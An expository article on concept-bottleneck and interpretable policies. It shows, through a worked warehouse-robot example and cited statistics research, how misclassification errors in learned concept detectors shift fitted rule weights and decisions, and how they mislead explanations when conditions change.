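# How errors in learned concept detectors distort interpretable policies and their explanations

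## Policies that read concepts, and the ways a detector can be wrong

In artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. Many policies that control robots or play games are deep neural networks, which turn raw sensor data into actions through arithmetic that no person can follow. One way to make a policy readable is to split it in two. First, a neural network detects which concepts, meaning human-named properties of the situation such as "spill ahead" or "door open", are present in the raw input. Then a rule that a person can read, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, determines the action from the network's outputs alone.

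The split's weak point is that the network makes mistakes. A mistake can spoil a single decision. Less obviously, mistakes can also alter the simple rule, which engineers usually fit to data. When those data contain the network's outputs instead of the true values, the errors change both the fitted rule and the reasons a person later reads off it. Statisticians call this problem measurement error. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) recount in *Reflection on modern methods* that Charles Spearman had a formula by 1904 for how much noisy measurement weakens a correlation, yet epidemiologists still rely on rules of thumb about such errors that are often wrong.

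### The two-part design

A learned detector g takes an input x, such as a camera image, and outputs readings g(x), one per concept. The transparent policy f, a readable rule, maps those readings to an action, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). In the pure form of the design, the image affects the action only through the readings.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this arrangement its usual name. Its models made predictions rather than choosing actions. One graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 yes/no attributes, such as wing colour. The researchers resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept, and added a training penalty that pulled each neuron towards the human label for its concept.

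A detector's reading can be hard, meaning a yes or no, or soft, meaning a number such as the probability that the detector assigns to the concept. According to *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the original concept bottleneck models passed soft readings to their second part, while a 2022 variant passed hard readings drawn at random using the detector's probability.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. All three need examples with an input x, concept labels c and a correct answer y.

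- Independent training fits the detector to the labels and, separately, fits the rule to the true labels by minimising the loss between f(c) and y. The rule receives readings only once the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits the detector in the same way, then freezes it and fits the rule to its readings, minimising the loss between f(g(x)) and y.
- Joint training fits both parts at once. It minimises the loss between f(g(x)) and y plus a weight λ times the loss between the readings and the concept labels, so the detector may give up some concept accuracy for better answers.

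On the X-rays, where grades ran from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with sequential or joint training. That gap is within the spread between training runs, and on the birds independent and sequential training did equally well. The difference was clearer when the researchers replaced every reading with the true value, after which the independently trained X-ray model did best. Koh and colleagues explain that true concepts and readings have different distributions, and a rule works best on the kind of data it was fitted to. With joint training at a very small λ, the readings had drifted so far from the named concepts that substituting the true values made the grades slightly worse. This symptom is related to leakage, in which a reading carries information that is not part of the concept's meaning.

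*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) applies the design to policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The learners were teams of robots defending a goal in a game of tag. The concepts included whether an opponent was within tagging range, which strategy the attackers were following, and where each opponent stood. The researchers trained the concepts and the policy jointly by subtracting a concept loss from the usual reward-seeking objective. One variant acted on the concepts alone, while another added a side channel of unnamed information in case the list of concepts left out something the policy needed.

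A concept layer does not by itself make a policy transparent. In both the tag game and the X-ray model, a small neural network computed the output from the concepts, so a person could read the network's inputs but not the rule it applied to them. When Koh and colleagues replaced this network in the X-ray model with a simple linear function, accuracy stayed about the same, but correcting the concept readings helped less, and they could not explain why.

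### What the design promises

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, name three advantages of policies that read concepts. The architecture itself makes the policy interpretable, engineers can trace a poor decision to a wrong reading, and people can intervene while the model is running by overwriting a reading with what they believe is the true value.

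There is strong evidence that intervention helps when the corrections are right. Correcting just two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the tag game, Zabounidis and colleagues moved policies from simulation to real robots, where the detector misjudged the attackers' strategy about half the time. The concepts-only policy won 25% of its 20 games, and 95% when every concept was corrected. An algorithm with access to the true values made those corrections, so 95% is closer to an upper limit than to what a human supervisor would achieve. Correcting more concepts did not always help more. Fixing only the opponents' positions and orientations gave a win rate of 80%, while fixing everything except the strategy gave 60%. Correction did not help the policy with the side channel, because nobody could overwrite the unnamed part.

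An intervention changes only the model's reading of a concept. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's reading of swelling can make its arthritis grade more accurate, but producing swelling in a patient would not give them arthritis. Explanations have the same limit. "The robot slowed because there was a spill" strictly means that the detector reported a spill and the rule slows the robot on such reports.

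All three advantages therefore depend on the detector, and its accuracy can also greatly affect performance. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, Raman and colleagues found that the reward reached at most 43 out of 100 when detectors were 85% accurate. With 95% accuracy and three concepts, it reached 77.

### A robot that should slow down for spills

Consider a warehouse robot that has a spill ahead of it in 20% of situations, a share called the prevalence. Slowing down carries a penalty of 0.5 for lost time, driving through a spill carries a penalty of 1, and driving on over a dry floor carries none. If the robot always knew whether there was a spill ahead, it should slow down exactly when there was one.

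The robot has a detector instead, with a sensitivity (the chance that it reports a spill when there is one) and a specificity (the chance that it reports no spill when there is none) of 0.9 each. The robot also reads a second concept, "near the wash station", without error. This concept holds in 80% of the situations with a spill and 20% of those without. It has no effect of its own, so a dry floor beside the wash station is as safe as a dry floor anywhere else. Given whether there is a spill, the detector's errors do not depend on where the robot is.

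In 1,000 situations the detector's reports fall out as follows.

| | Spill ahead | No spill | Total | Share with a spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a spill | 180 | 80 | 260 | 0.69 |
| Detector reports none | 20 | 720 | 740 | 0.027 |
| All situations | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 0.20 |

The last column holds the posterior, the probability that the concept is present given the reading. Bayes' rule gives it directly. For a reported spill it is the chance of a true alarm divided by the chance of any alarm:

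(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

When the detector reports nothing, the probability that it has missed a spill is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.027.

The detector is right 90% of the time, but almost a third of its alarms are false. Dry floors outnumber spills four to one, so the detector has four times as many chances to raise a false alarm as to miss a spill. The posterior also depends on how common spills are. In a cleaner warehouse with spills in 2% of situations, the same detector would be right about only 16% of the spills it reported.

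Engineers can estimate all of these numbers from a validation sample, a set of cases with both the reading and a trusted label. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* gives the formulas. Sensitivity and specificity are proportions within a column of the table, where cases share the same truth, and the posterior is a proportion within a row, where cases share the same reading.

### Kinds of error

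Two equally accurate detectors can do very different damage, depending on how their errors relate to the concept's true value, the outcome and errors in other readings.

The oldest distinction is between classical and Berkson error. In classical error, the recorded values scatter around the true value, as repeated blood pressure measurements of one patient do. *Does Timing Matter?* (Sherlock, Boon and colleagues, 2026) writes this as W = X + U, where W is the recorded value, X the true value and U the error. In the strict definition, the error also averages zero and is independent of the true value. In Berkson error, the true values scatter around the recorded one, so X = W + U. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (Boe, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a health study that assigns every worker the average exposure of their occupational group, although individual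 exposures vary around that average. Classical error in a single variable typically shrinks its estimated effect towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation, whereas Berkson error can leave the estimate unbiased if the error is unrelated to the outcome and to the other variables in the model.

A yes/no concept cannot have classical error, which averages zero whatever the true value is. If a spill is coded as 1 and no spill as 0, a wrong "yes" is an error of +1 and can happen only when there is no spill, while a wrong "no" is an error of −1 and can happen only when there is one. The robot's detector therefore errs by +0.1 on average on a dry floor and by −0.1 in front of a spill. *Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment* (2024) shows that only a detector with no errors averages zero in both cases. Otherwise, the error is negatively correlated with the truth. *Inference on Local Average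 Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* (2018) gives their covariance as minus the sum of the two error rates, multiplied by the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which for the robot is −(0.1 + 0.1) × 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.032.

Statisticians call error in categorical variables misclassification. In *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026) trace the point about yes/no variables to a 1973 paper by Aigner and warn that intuitions from classical error do not easily carry over. They also cite earlier work in which labels from classifiers with error rates below 1% still substantially biased economists' estimates.

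Berkson error, by contrast, is possible for a yes/no concept, at least in the sense that the error averages zero at each recorded value. Suppose the robot records 0.69 when the detector reports a spill and 0.027 when it does not, so that each value equals the share of those cases with a spill. The error is still not fully independent of the recorded value, because the true answer varies far more when the detector reports a spill than when it does not.

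A second distinction is whether the error carries information about the outcome, here the cost of driving on, once the true concepts are known. The error is differential if it does and non-differential otherwise. Dust on the lens that hides one spill in ten, dangerous or not, causes non-differential error. But suppose the detector tends to miss small puddles, which also have a low cost to drive through. A missed spill is then likely to be harmless, so the reading predicts the cost even among situations that all contain a spill. This error is differential, although the detector has no access to the cost. Van Smeden and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine. People with a strong family history of a disease may recall that history more accurately and are also more likely to fall ill, so the error is differential even when researchers ask about family history years before any diagnosis.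 The warehouse example assumes non-differential error throughout.

Errors in several concepts can also be independent or shared. Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold (2020), in *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications*, call misclassification of two variables independent if, given the true values, the probability of any pair of readings is the product of their separate probabilities. For example, a robot that looks for spills and people might miss each 10% of the time. When both are present, it misses both in 1% of cases if the misses come from unrelated faults in two cameras, but in 10% if glare on a single camera causes every miss.

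Designers often assume that detector errors are independent because this makes the calculations tractable. Raman and colleagues do so in one of their methods for choosing concepts. If a detector has accuracy a in every situation, two situations that differ in a concept receive different readings with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 0.82 for the robot's detector. (The second term covers cases where both readings are wrong, so the situations still receive different readings, but swapped.) Without such an assumption, designers can guarantee little, because accuracy measures how often a detector is wrong but not in which situations. The same paper proves that for any imperfect detectors, the errors can be placed so that the two situations whose consequences differ most receive identical readings.

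### Two questions about the same rule

When a detector's readings differ from the true concepts, "the correct policy" can mean either the right rule over the true concepts or the rule over the readings that produces the best actions. These two rules are different for the warehouse robot.

If the robot knew the true concepts, it should slow down for a spill and ignore location. If it has only the readings, it should slow down whenever the probability of a spill exceeds 0.5, because slowing carries a penalty of 0.5 and driving on carries an expected penalty equal to that probability. The probability depends on location. Near the wash station, half of all situations contain a spill, and a reported spill is real with probability 0.9. Elsewhere spills are rare, and a reported spill is real with probability 0.36. The robot should therefore slow for reported spills only near the wash station.

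A supervisor who read that rule as a claim about danger would wrongly conclude that spills matter only near the wash station. But deleting location from the rule to make it look right would make the robot's decisions worse.

Independent training fits the rule to true concepts, so the result is meant to be right about the world, but it is then run on detector readings it was not made for. Sequential training instead looks for the rule that acts best on those readings. More data will not remove the difference between the two rules. Van Smeden and colleagues point out that a larger sample moves an estimate closer to the value implied by the error-ridden data, which need not be the true one. With enough data, sequential training will reliably produce a rule that gives weight to the wash station.

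## How detector errors change the weights of a learned rule

A short calculation shows how much weight the wash station gains and how much the spill reading loses. Suppose engineers train the robot by imitation. An expert who can see the floor drives it through many situations and slows exactly when there is a spill. For each situation, the engineers record the readings and the action, 1 for slowing and 0 for driving on. They then use least squares to fit a linear policy, a constant plus a weighted sum of the readings, choosing the constant and weights that minimize the average squared gap between the policy's output and the expert's action.

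If the engineers could use the true concepts, least squares would recover the expert's rule, with a weight of 1 on "spill ahead" and 0 on "near the wash station". Because they have to use the detectors' readings instead, least squares gives different weights.

### One concept: the weight shrinks

In the simplest case, the spill reading is the only input. Because the reading is either yes or no, the fitted line passes through the expert's average action when the detector reports a spill and the average when it reports none. The weight on the reading is the difference between these two averages.

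The expert slowed exactly when a spill was real, so the two averages are the posteriors calculated earlier: 0.692 after a report and 0.027 after none. Statisticians call the first the positive predictive value (PPV). The second is one minus the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of "no spill" readings that are right. So the weight is

b = PPV − (1 − NPV) = PPV + NPV − 1 = 0.692 + 0.973 − 1 = 0.665.

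If the expert's true weight on the concept were β instead of 1, the difference between the averages would be multiplied by β, and the fitted weight would be β × (PPV + NPV − 1). This is attenuation for a yes/no concept. In this example, a detector that is right nine times in ten reduces the concept's fitted weight by a third.

The multiplier also depends on how common the concept is. With the same detector, it would be 0.8 in a warehouse where half of all situations contain a spill, but only 0.15 in one where 2% do. This matters when comparing weights to see what an expert cares about, because two concepts that the expert treats alike will get different weights if one is rarer, even if their detectors are equally accurate.

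### Several concepts: the lost weight moves

With several readings, least squares also has to account for how they vary together. Write W for the list of readings, C for the true concepts, β for the expert's weights and A for the action. The fitted weights are then Var(W)⁻¹ Cov(W, A), where Var(W) is the table of variances and covariances among the readings, and Cov(W, A) lists each reading's covariance with the action. The expert's action is a constant plus the weighted sum of the true concepts, so Cov(W, A) equals Cov(W, C) β. Substituting gives the general result:

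b = Var(W)⁻¹ Cov(W, C) β.

The result still holds if other things influence the expert, as long as those influences are uncorrelated with the readings.

*Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates* (Dias, Motta and Aono, 2025) derives this formula for one misclassified variable with any number of categories. Its version for several variables sets every covariance between different variables to zero. For the robot, this would give weights of 0.665 and 0, which would be wrong because spills and the wash station are correlated.

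The full calculation needs five numbers. The spill reading has variance 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924, location has variance 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.2176, and their covariance is 0.0768. The covariance with the true spill is 0.128 for the spill reading and 0.096 for location. The two weights must therefore satisfy

0.1924 × b(spill) + 0.0768 × b(station) = 0.128

0.0768 × b(spill) + 0.2176 × b(station) = 0.096

The solution is b(spill) = 0.57 and b(station) = 0.24. The spill weight fell further than it did with one input, and station, which the expert ignored, now has almost half as much weight as spill, which determined every action.

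The reason is easier to see after splitting 1,000 situations by reading and location.

| | Situations | Real spills | Share in which the expert slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill reported, near the station | 160 | 144 | 0.90 |
| Spill reported, elsewhere | 100 | 36 | 0.36 |
| None reported, near the station | 160 | 16 | 0.10 |
| None reported, elsewhere | 580 | 4 | 0.007 |

In the first two rows, the detector's reading is the same, yet the expert slowed far more often near the station. This is because the expert was responding to the floor, not the location, and more of the reported spills near the station were real. The fitted rule cannot use what the expert saw, but it can use location as evidence about whether the detector is right, so location receives some of the weight that the true concept would have had.

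Both weights are averages of gaps in the last column. Moving to the station raises the expert's rate of slowing by 0.54 after a report and by 0.09 after none, and 0.24 lies between the two. Likewise, a report raises the rate by 0.80 near the station and 0.35 elsewhere, and these average to 0.57. (Least squares gives more say to comparisons with more cases and a more even split.)

The poorer the detector, the more weight moves to location. With a perfect detector, location has nothing left to explain, so location's weight is 0. With no spill detector, location alone would receive a weight of 0.44.

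Economists face the same problem when they use a classifier's labels as a variable in a regression. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, prove that errors in the labels also bias the coefficients of accurately measured variables that are correlated with the mislabeled one. This matters even to researchers who include the label only as a control. Christensen and colleagues add that the bias in these other coefficients has a further term when false positives and false negatives are not equally common, as in the robot's case, with 80 false alarms and 20 misses in 1,000 situations.

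### When errors are shared or depend on the outcome

Detector errors shrink the weight of the misread concept in least squares with a single input, provided the errors are unrelated to anything else. With several inputs, or in a nonlinear model such as logistic regression, even unrelated errors can push a weight away from zero, and systematic errors can push it in any direction. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) calls it a widespread misconception that detector errors at least make a rule cautious by shrinking the weight.

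Errors that two detectors share can reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose a second detector detects pallets, which are present in 20% of situations whether or not there is a spill. The expert now controls the braking force and applies 1 for a spill plus 0.1 for a pallet. Each detector is wrong in 10% of situations. If the errors are unrelated, both weights shrink by the same factor, to 0.665 and 0.067. But if a faulty camera feeds both detectors and they are always wrong at the same time, the general formula gives weights of 0.673 and −0.047. The fitted rule then brakes slightly less when a pallet is reported, although the expert brakes slightly more when one is present.

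This happens because a spill report is right 90% of the time without a pallet report but only 36% of the time with one, since the camera fault produces more reports of both together than real spills beside real pallets do. Least squares therefore uses the pallet reading as evidence that the spill reading is false.

Differential error can increase a weight. It cannot arise if the expert acts only on the listed concepts, because the true concepts then determine the action and the detector's errors carry no further information about it. But real experts also respond to things that are not listed. Suppose this one also slows for loose packaging, which lies on a tenth of the dry floors, and that packaging always causes a false alarm and nothing else does. With the true concept as input, the spill weight would be 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and unrelated errors would shrink it to 0.60. With the packaging-related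 errors, the detector's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.9, but the expert slows in all 260 situations with a reported spill and in 20 of the other 740, which gives a weight of 1 − 0.027 = 0.97.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on a yes/no concept, present half the time, and a second, correlated variable measured without error. They then replaced the concept with a classifier's labels. When the errors were unrelated to the outcome, a classifier with 72% accuracy produced a weight that was much too small. In a second simulation, the classifier instead made fewer false positives and more false negatives at higher values of the outcome. The weight then had the wrong sign, even though the classifier was slightly more accurate, at 74%.

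The same paper includes a less extreme case from real data. Perspective, a classifier built by Google's sister company Jigsaw, labels online comments as toxic or not. On 448,000 comments from news sites, it agreed with human annotators 92% of the time, but it was more likely to mislabel a comment as toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. The researchers ran a regression to predict such mentions from toxicity, the number of likes and the interaction of the two. With Perspective's labels in place of human ones, an analyst would wrongly dismiss a direct relationship between likes and mentions of identity, even though the number of likes contained no classification error. The case shows a highly accurate classifier distorting the coefficient of a different variable, though it is not a clean example of weight moving between correlated inputs, because Perspective's errors depended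 on the outcome.

A detector's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its errors distort the weights, yet researchers rarely do more than report it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, published between 2013 and 2021, that used machine learning to classify text. They found that 85% reported measures of classifier performance, but only one study used a method to correct the bias caused by classifier errors.

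### More data narrows the estimate around the wrong value

The formula for b doesn't include sample size, so recording more situations makes the estimated weight more precise without reducing its bias. A 95% confidence interval for the robot's one-concept weight runs from roughly 0.48 to 0.85 with 100 situations, and from about 0.65 to 0.68 with 10,000. Both intervals exclude the true weight of 1, but the second looks far more trustworthy because it is narrower.

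Battaglia and colleagues study the case where a classifier is very accurate and the dataset is very large, so that labelling error and sampling error are about the same size. They compare the two errors using κ, the square root of the sample size, multiplied by the share of cases that are false positives. If κ is close to zero, labelling error is negligible. Otherwise, the estimate varies between samples as much as it would with perfect labels, but it is biased. The usual confidence interval is therefore centred on the wrong value even though its width is correct, whereas economists concerned about machine-made labels had mostly worried about the width.

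Even a very small error rate can make confidence intervals miss the true weight. In one of their simulations, the true weight was 2, the sample had 25,000 cases, and 1.2% of the labels were wrong. If the errors fall evenly on both labels, the one-concept formula gives a fitted weight of about 1.95. That shortfall of 0.05, or 2.5%, is larger than the margin of error at this sample size, which is about ±0.03. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 5% of the time. Here κ is about 1, while for the robot with 10,000 recorded situations it would be 100 × 0.08 = 8.

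The effect can also be large in practice. Battaglia and colleagues took 1.27 million American job postings from January 2022 and, within each occupation, regressed the log wage on whether the job allowed remote work. A language model had labeled the postings for remote work, with 39 false positives and 34 false negatives in a test on 4,050 human-labeled postings. The average size of the coefficient was 0.226 with the original labels and 0.337 after a correction based on the false-positive rate. Only 17.3% of the uncorrected estimates fell inside the corrected 95% intervals.

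Errors of about 1% may matter so much because remote jobs are rare in some occupations. Where three postings in a hundred are remote, one false positive per hundred postings makes a quarter of the "remote" labels wrong. The corrected figures are still approximate because the correction applies a single false-positive rate to every occupation. If the classifier has a lower false-positive rate in occupations with few remote jobs, the correction will be too large there.

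In another of their applications, the researchers varied the error themselves. They reanalysed a study of 916 chief executives that used time diaries to place each on a scale from "manager" to "leader" and related the score to company sales. When they kept only a tenth of each diary, which made the score noisier, its coefficient fell from 0.40 to 0.21 and the interval included zero. The coefficient of company size, which did not come from the diaries, rose from 1.21 to 1.24. A rise would be expected if weight shifted from the score to company size, but this one is well within the margin of error. The coefficients were much steadier in a model that estimated the scores and the regression together. The score's coefficient went from 0.40 to 0.44, and the one for company size did not change.

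### What carries over from regressions to policies

The formula applies to any linear policy fitted to an expert's actions by least squares, as long as the expert sees the true concept values and the policy receives the detector's readings. If the expert instead drives the robot from a screen that shows only the detector's output, the expert's actions follow the readings, and least squares recovers a weight of 1 on the spill reading and 0 on location. These weights would describe the expert correctly, but the expert would be driving through every spill the detector missed.

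Biased weights may be useful in a policy, even though a biased coefficient is useless to an economist estimating the effect of remote work on wages. Under the conditions in which the engineers collected the data, the weighted sum of the readings with weights 0.57 and 0.24 predicts the expert's action better than any other weighted sum. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, make this point about behavioural cloning, the standard method of fitting a policy to recorded expert actions. They consider it sensible to include noisy measurements as long as neither the hidden state nor the measurement process changes between training and use.

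When conditions do change, more demonstrations do not remove the bias. Suppose the warehouse repairs a leak at the wash station, so that spills are as rare there as elsewhere, occurring in about 6% of situations. The best weights for the same detector become 0.35 for a reported spill and 0 for being near the station, but the robot still uses 0.57 and 0.24. An engineer who had read the 0.24 as the expert's opinion of wash stations would have no reason to expect the repair to matter.

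Bo and Ghassami tested such changes using hourly vital signs from intensive care patients. They simulated a clinician whose decisions depended partly on the patient's blood lactate, and gave the learner only a noisy version of the lactate value. A policy that used this value became much worse when its noise changed between training and testing. A policy that left the value out relied on the relationship between lactate and the vital signs, so it did worse on a different mix of patients. Their proposed method chooses, for each set of vital signs, the action that the expert would take most often across the whole population's lactate levels. This makes the policy insensitive to changes in the noise, but it also ignores what the measurement shows about the individual patient.

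The size of the effect is harder to generalize to nonlinear policies. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained neural networks to control a simulated robot arm from 200 human demonstrations per task, adding random noise to the recorded position of the object the arm had to pick up but not to the arm's own position. The demonstrators steer the arm towards the object, so the arm's position is a clue to where the object is, much as the wash station is a clue to a spill.

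For a noisy measurement of a continuous quantity, the standard formula multiplies the policy's response to the reading by

α = V / (V + s²),

where s² is the variance of the noise and V is the variance of the object's true position that remains once the error-free inputs are known. The better the arm's position predicts the object's, the smaller V is, and the less the policy should respond to the noisy reading. In one task, a linear model of the demonstrations could predict the object's position from the arm's to within about 30 mm. With noise of 12 mm, that gives α = 900 / (900 + 144) = 0.86. The main type of network tested, a diffusion policy, kept only 23% of its response. It behaved as if the arm's position revealed the object's to within 6.5 mm.

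The weight moved in the direction the theory predicts, but far more of it moved than a calculation from the data predicted. Malili could restore the formula's accuracy by estimating V from a trained policy instead of the demonstrations. After one such measurement, the formula predicted the response at other noise levels with an average error of 0.025 in ten tests, compared with 0.37 for the standard calculation.

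The amount of data also had an effect that is absent from the linear case. A simpler type of network kept 36% of its response when trained on 50 demonstrations, 50% with 100 and 60% with 200. According to Malili, a flexible network trained on few demonstrations overestimates how closely the arm and object are linked, and so relies on that link too much. For such a network, more data can change the weight itself as well as make the estimate more precise.

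Responding less to a noisy reading protected the robot from errors in that reading only while a human was moving the arm. Once the policy controls the arm, the arm's position reflects the policy's own earlier guesses about the object, so it no longer provides independent evidence of where the object is. When Malili shifted the reading by 10 mm for a whole attempt, the arm's aim moved by more than α predicted in all 15 policies that met the test's conditions, and eight of them followed the false position almost completely. These experiments used artificial noise on a single measured position, and nobody has shown how well the formula works for policies that take camera images as input.

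## How detector errors change the decisions

Distorted weights do not always change what the robot does. The linear policy above has weights of 0.57 for a reported spill and 0.24 for the wash station, and a constant of about −0.02. Suppose the robot slows whenever the policy's output is above 0.5. The output is 0.78 for a reported spill near the station and 0.54 for a reported spill elsewhere. Without a report, it is 0.22 near the station and −0.02 elsewhere. The robot therefore slows for every reported spill and nothing else, as it would if location had no weight.

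A decision tree learned from the same data gives a different result. A tree sorts situations into groups with a series of yes/no questions and usually assigns each group the expert's most common action there. After a reported spill, the expert slowed in 90% of situations near the station but in only 36% elsewhere, so the tree makes the robot slow for reported spills only near the station. Least squares could not fit this difference because a weighted sum has to add the same amount for location whether or not the detector reports a spill, and the resulting compromise put the 36% group at 0.54.

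### The probability at which slowing pays

Whether the tree's actions are better depends on the costs. As before, the robot should slow when the probability of a spill is above 0.5, which is the cost of slowing divided by the cost of driving through a spill. The expert slowed exactly when there was a spill, so the share of cases in which the expert slowed equals the probability of a spill.

| Reading and location | Probability of a spill, and so the expected cost of driving on | Cost of slowing | Cheaper action |
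|---|---|---|---|
| Spill reported, near the station | 0.90 | 0.5 | Slow |
| Spill reported, elsewhere | 0.36 | 0.5 | Drive on |
| None reported, near the station | 0.10 | 0.5 | Drive on |
| None reported, elsewhere | 0.007 | 0.5 | Drive on |

The tree therefore picks the action with the lower expected penalty in all four cases. But if the penalty for slowing were 0.3, the robot should slow for every reported spill, and the best rule would not use location. If the penalty were 0.05, the robot should also slow near the wash station when the detector reports nothing. The detector and the probabilities are the same each time, so how the best rule uses location depends on the penalties as well as on the detector's errors.

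A tree that copies the expert's most common action does not account for this. It matches the best rule here because slowing only for reports near the station gives the lowest total penalty whenever the penalty for slowing is between 0.36 and 0.90. If the penalty for slowing were 0.3, the same tree would incur a total penalty of 0.104 per situation, compared with 0.098 for slowing at every report.

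The table also assumes that the detector's errors are non-differential. For such errors, the average outcome for a reported category is a weighted average of the true categories' average outcomes, where each weight is the probability of that true category given the report (Zhao and Wang, *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate*). If the report instead shifts the average outcome within a true category by up to Δ, the weighted average is off by at most Δ.

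For the robot, the value closest to the threshold is 0.36, which is 0.14 below it. If the detector tends to miss small, harmless puddles, the spills it does report are worse than average to drive through. This could change the best action only if it shifted the average cost of driving on by at least 0.14. Modest differential error would change the expected costs but not the tree.

### Fewer stops, more spills

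With perfect detection, the robot would slow 200 times in 1,000 situations, for a total penalty of 100, or 0.100 per situation. If the same rule uses the detector's readings, the robot slows 260 times, for a penalty of 130, and drives through the 20 spills that the detector missed, which raises the average penalty to 0.150 per situation. With the tree, the robot slows only 160 times, for a penalty of 80, and drives through 56 spills, for an average of 0.136 per situation.

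Detector errors thus add 0.050 to the cost of the right rule, and the tree recovers 0.014 of that. No rule that uses only these two readings can recover the rest.

The tree lowers the total cost because the robot makes 100 fewer stops, but the robot also drives through 56 spills instead of 20, which a safety engineer might not accept. The saving depends on the cost figures being right. If driving through a spill had a cost above about 1.4 instead of 1, slowing for every report would give the lower total cost.

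### The case for leaving the errors in

Many statisticians hold that prediction, unlike estimation, needs no correction for measurement error. Carroll, Delaigle and Hall explain the reasoning in *Nonparametric Prediction in Measurement Error Models*. If only noisy values will be available in future, the goal is to predict the expected outcome given a noisy value. An ordinary regression of past outcomes on past noisy values estimates this, provided the errors in the new values have the same distribution as those in the old ones. For example, the warehouse tree is the best guide to acting on this detector's reports in this warehouse.

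Kukush and Senko (2020), in *Prediction in polynomial errors-in-variables models*, proved a strong version of this claim for linear and polynomial models. Ordinary least squares gives the wrong weights for the true variables, but with enough data its predictions from noisy values approach the best possible ones. They call estimates that recover the true weights "useless in the prediction problem".

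Their proof assumes that the mismeasured variable and its errors follow normal distributions, and that the accurately measured variables are independent of it. The robot's concepts meet neither condition, since they are yes/no and spills cluster around the wash station. This is why least squares could estimate a 54% chance of a spill for a group whose actual chance was 36%. For nonlinear models other than polynomials, Kukush and Senko recommend modelling the relation between the outcome and the noisy values directly, instead of putting noisy values into the formula that holds for the true ones. A tree with a separate estimate for each combination of readings models that relation directly.

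*Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024) adds that knowing exactly how the outcome depends on the true variable and how the errors arise is not enough to make a prediction. The robot would also need to know how common spills are in each part of the warehouse.

### Moving the robot to another site

Suppose the company moves the robot to a second warehouse. Spills still occur in 20% of situations, the robot is still near a wash station in 32%, and the detector is as accurate as before, but spills at the new site are unrelated to location. A reported spill is therefore real with probability 0.69 wherever the robot is, so it should slow for every reported spill.

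With the old tree, it ignores the 68% of reports that come from elsewhere in the building. In 1,000 situations it slows about 83 times and drives through about 142 of the 200 spills. The average loss is 0.184 per situation, not much better than the 0.200 for never slowing. Slowing for every report gives a loss of 0.150, as it did at the first site.

An engineer who checked the detector's accuracy, the frequency of spills and the time spent near wash stations before the move would have found nothing wrong. The tree also relied on the association between spills and location, which none of those checks measures.

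Using the tree at the second warehouse loses 0.034, more than twice what it gains at the first. If the company had to use one rule at both warehouses, the simple rule would perform better overall once the robot spent more than about 29% of its time at the second.

Improving the detector can also make the tree outdated. Suppose new cameras at the first site raise sensitivity and specificity to 0.99. A reported spill away from the station is then real with probability 0.86, so the robot should slow for it. The old tree's loss falls from 0.136 to 0.122, but the simple rule's falls further, from 0.150 to 0.105. The simple rule outperforms the tree once the detector is right more than about 94% of the time.

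Human corrections have the same effect. If a supervisor corrected every wrong reading, the tree would still send the robot through the spills that are away from the station.

| Rule | First site | Second site | First site, with the truth in place of every reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow for every reported spill | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| Slow for reported spills near the station only | 0.136 | 0.184 | 0.120 |
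| Never slow | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The last column fits Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray results, in which the model trained on true concepts did best once people corrected the concept readings.

Medical researchers often see such changes between hospitals. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) points out that hospitals use different imaging machines and settings, their mix of patients varies, and the associations between predictors and outcomes can vary. Even within one hospital, the population drifts as care and referral patterns change. The paper recommends developing models on data from several centres, testing them on centres not used for fitting, and considering local checks and updates.

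### What to do when the errors will differ

If readings will have different errors in use than in the training data, engineers can either collect training data with matching errors or try to correct for the difference. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings on the performance of prediction* favours matching. Ideally, developers of medical models should use measurements like those clinicians will have in practice, even if more precise ones are available. A model built on unusually precise data can give badly calibrated risks in an ordinary clinic, much as an overfitted model does. Correction would probably be of limited use, according to the paper, because it needs individual patients' data from both settings and differences in measurement are hard to separate from other differences between the settings.

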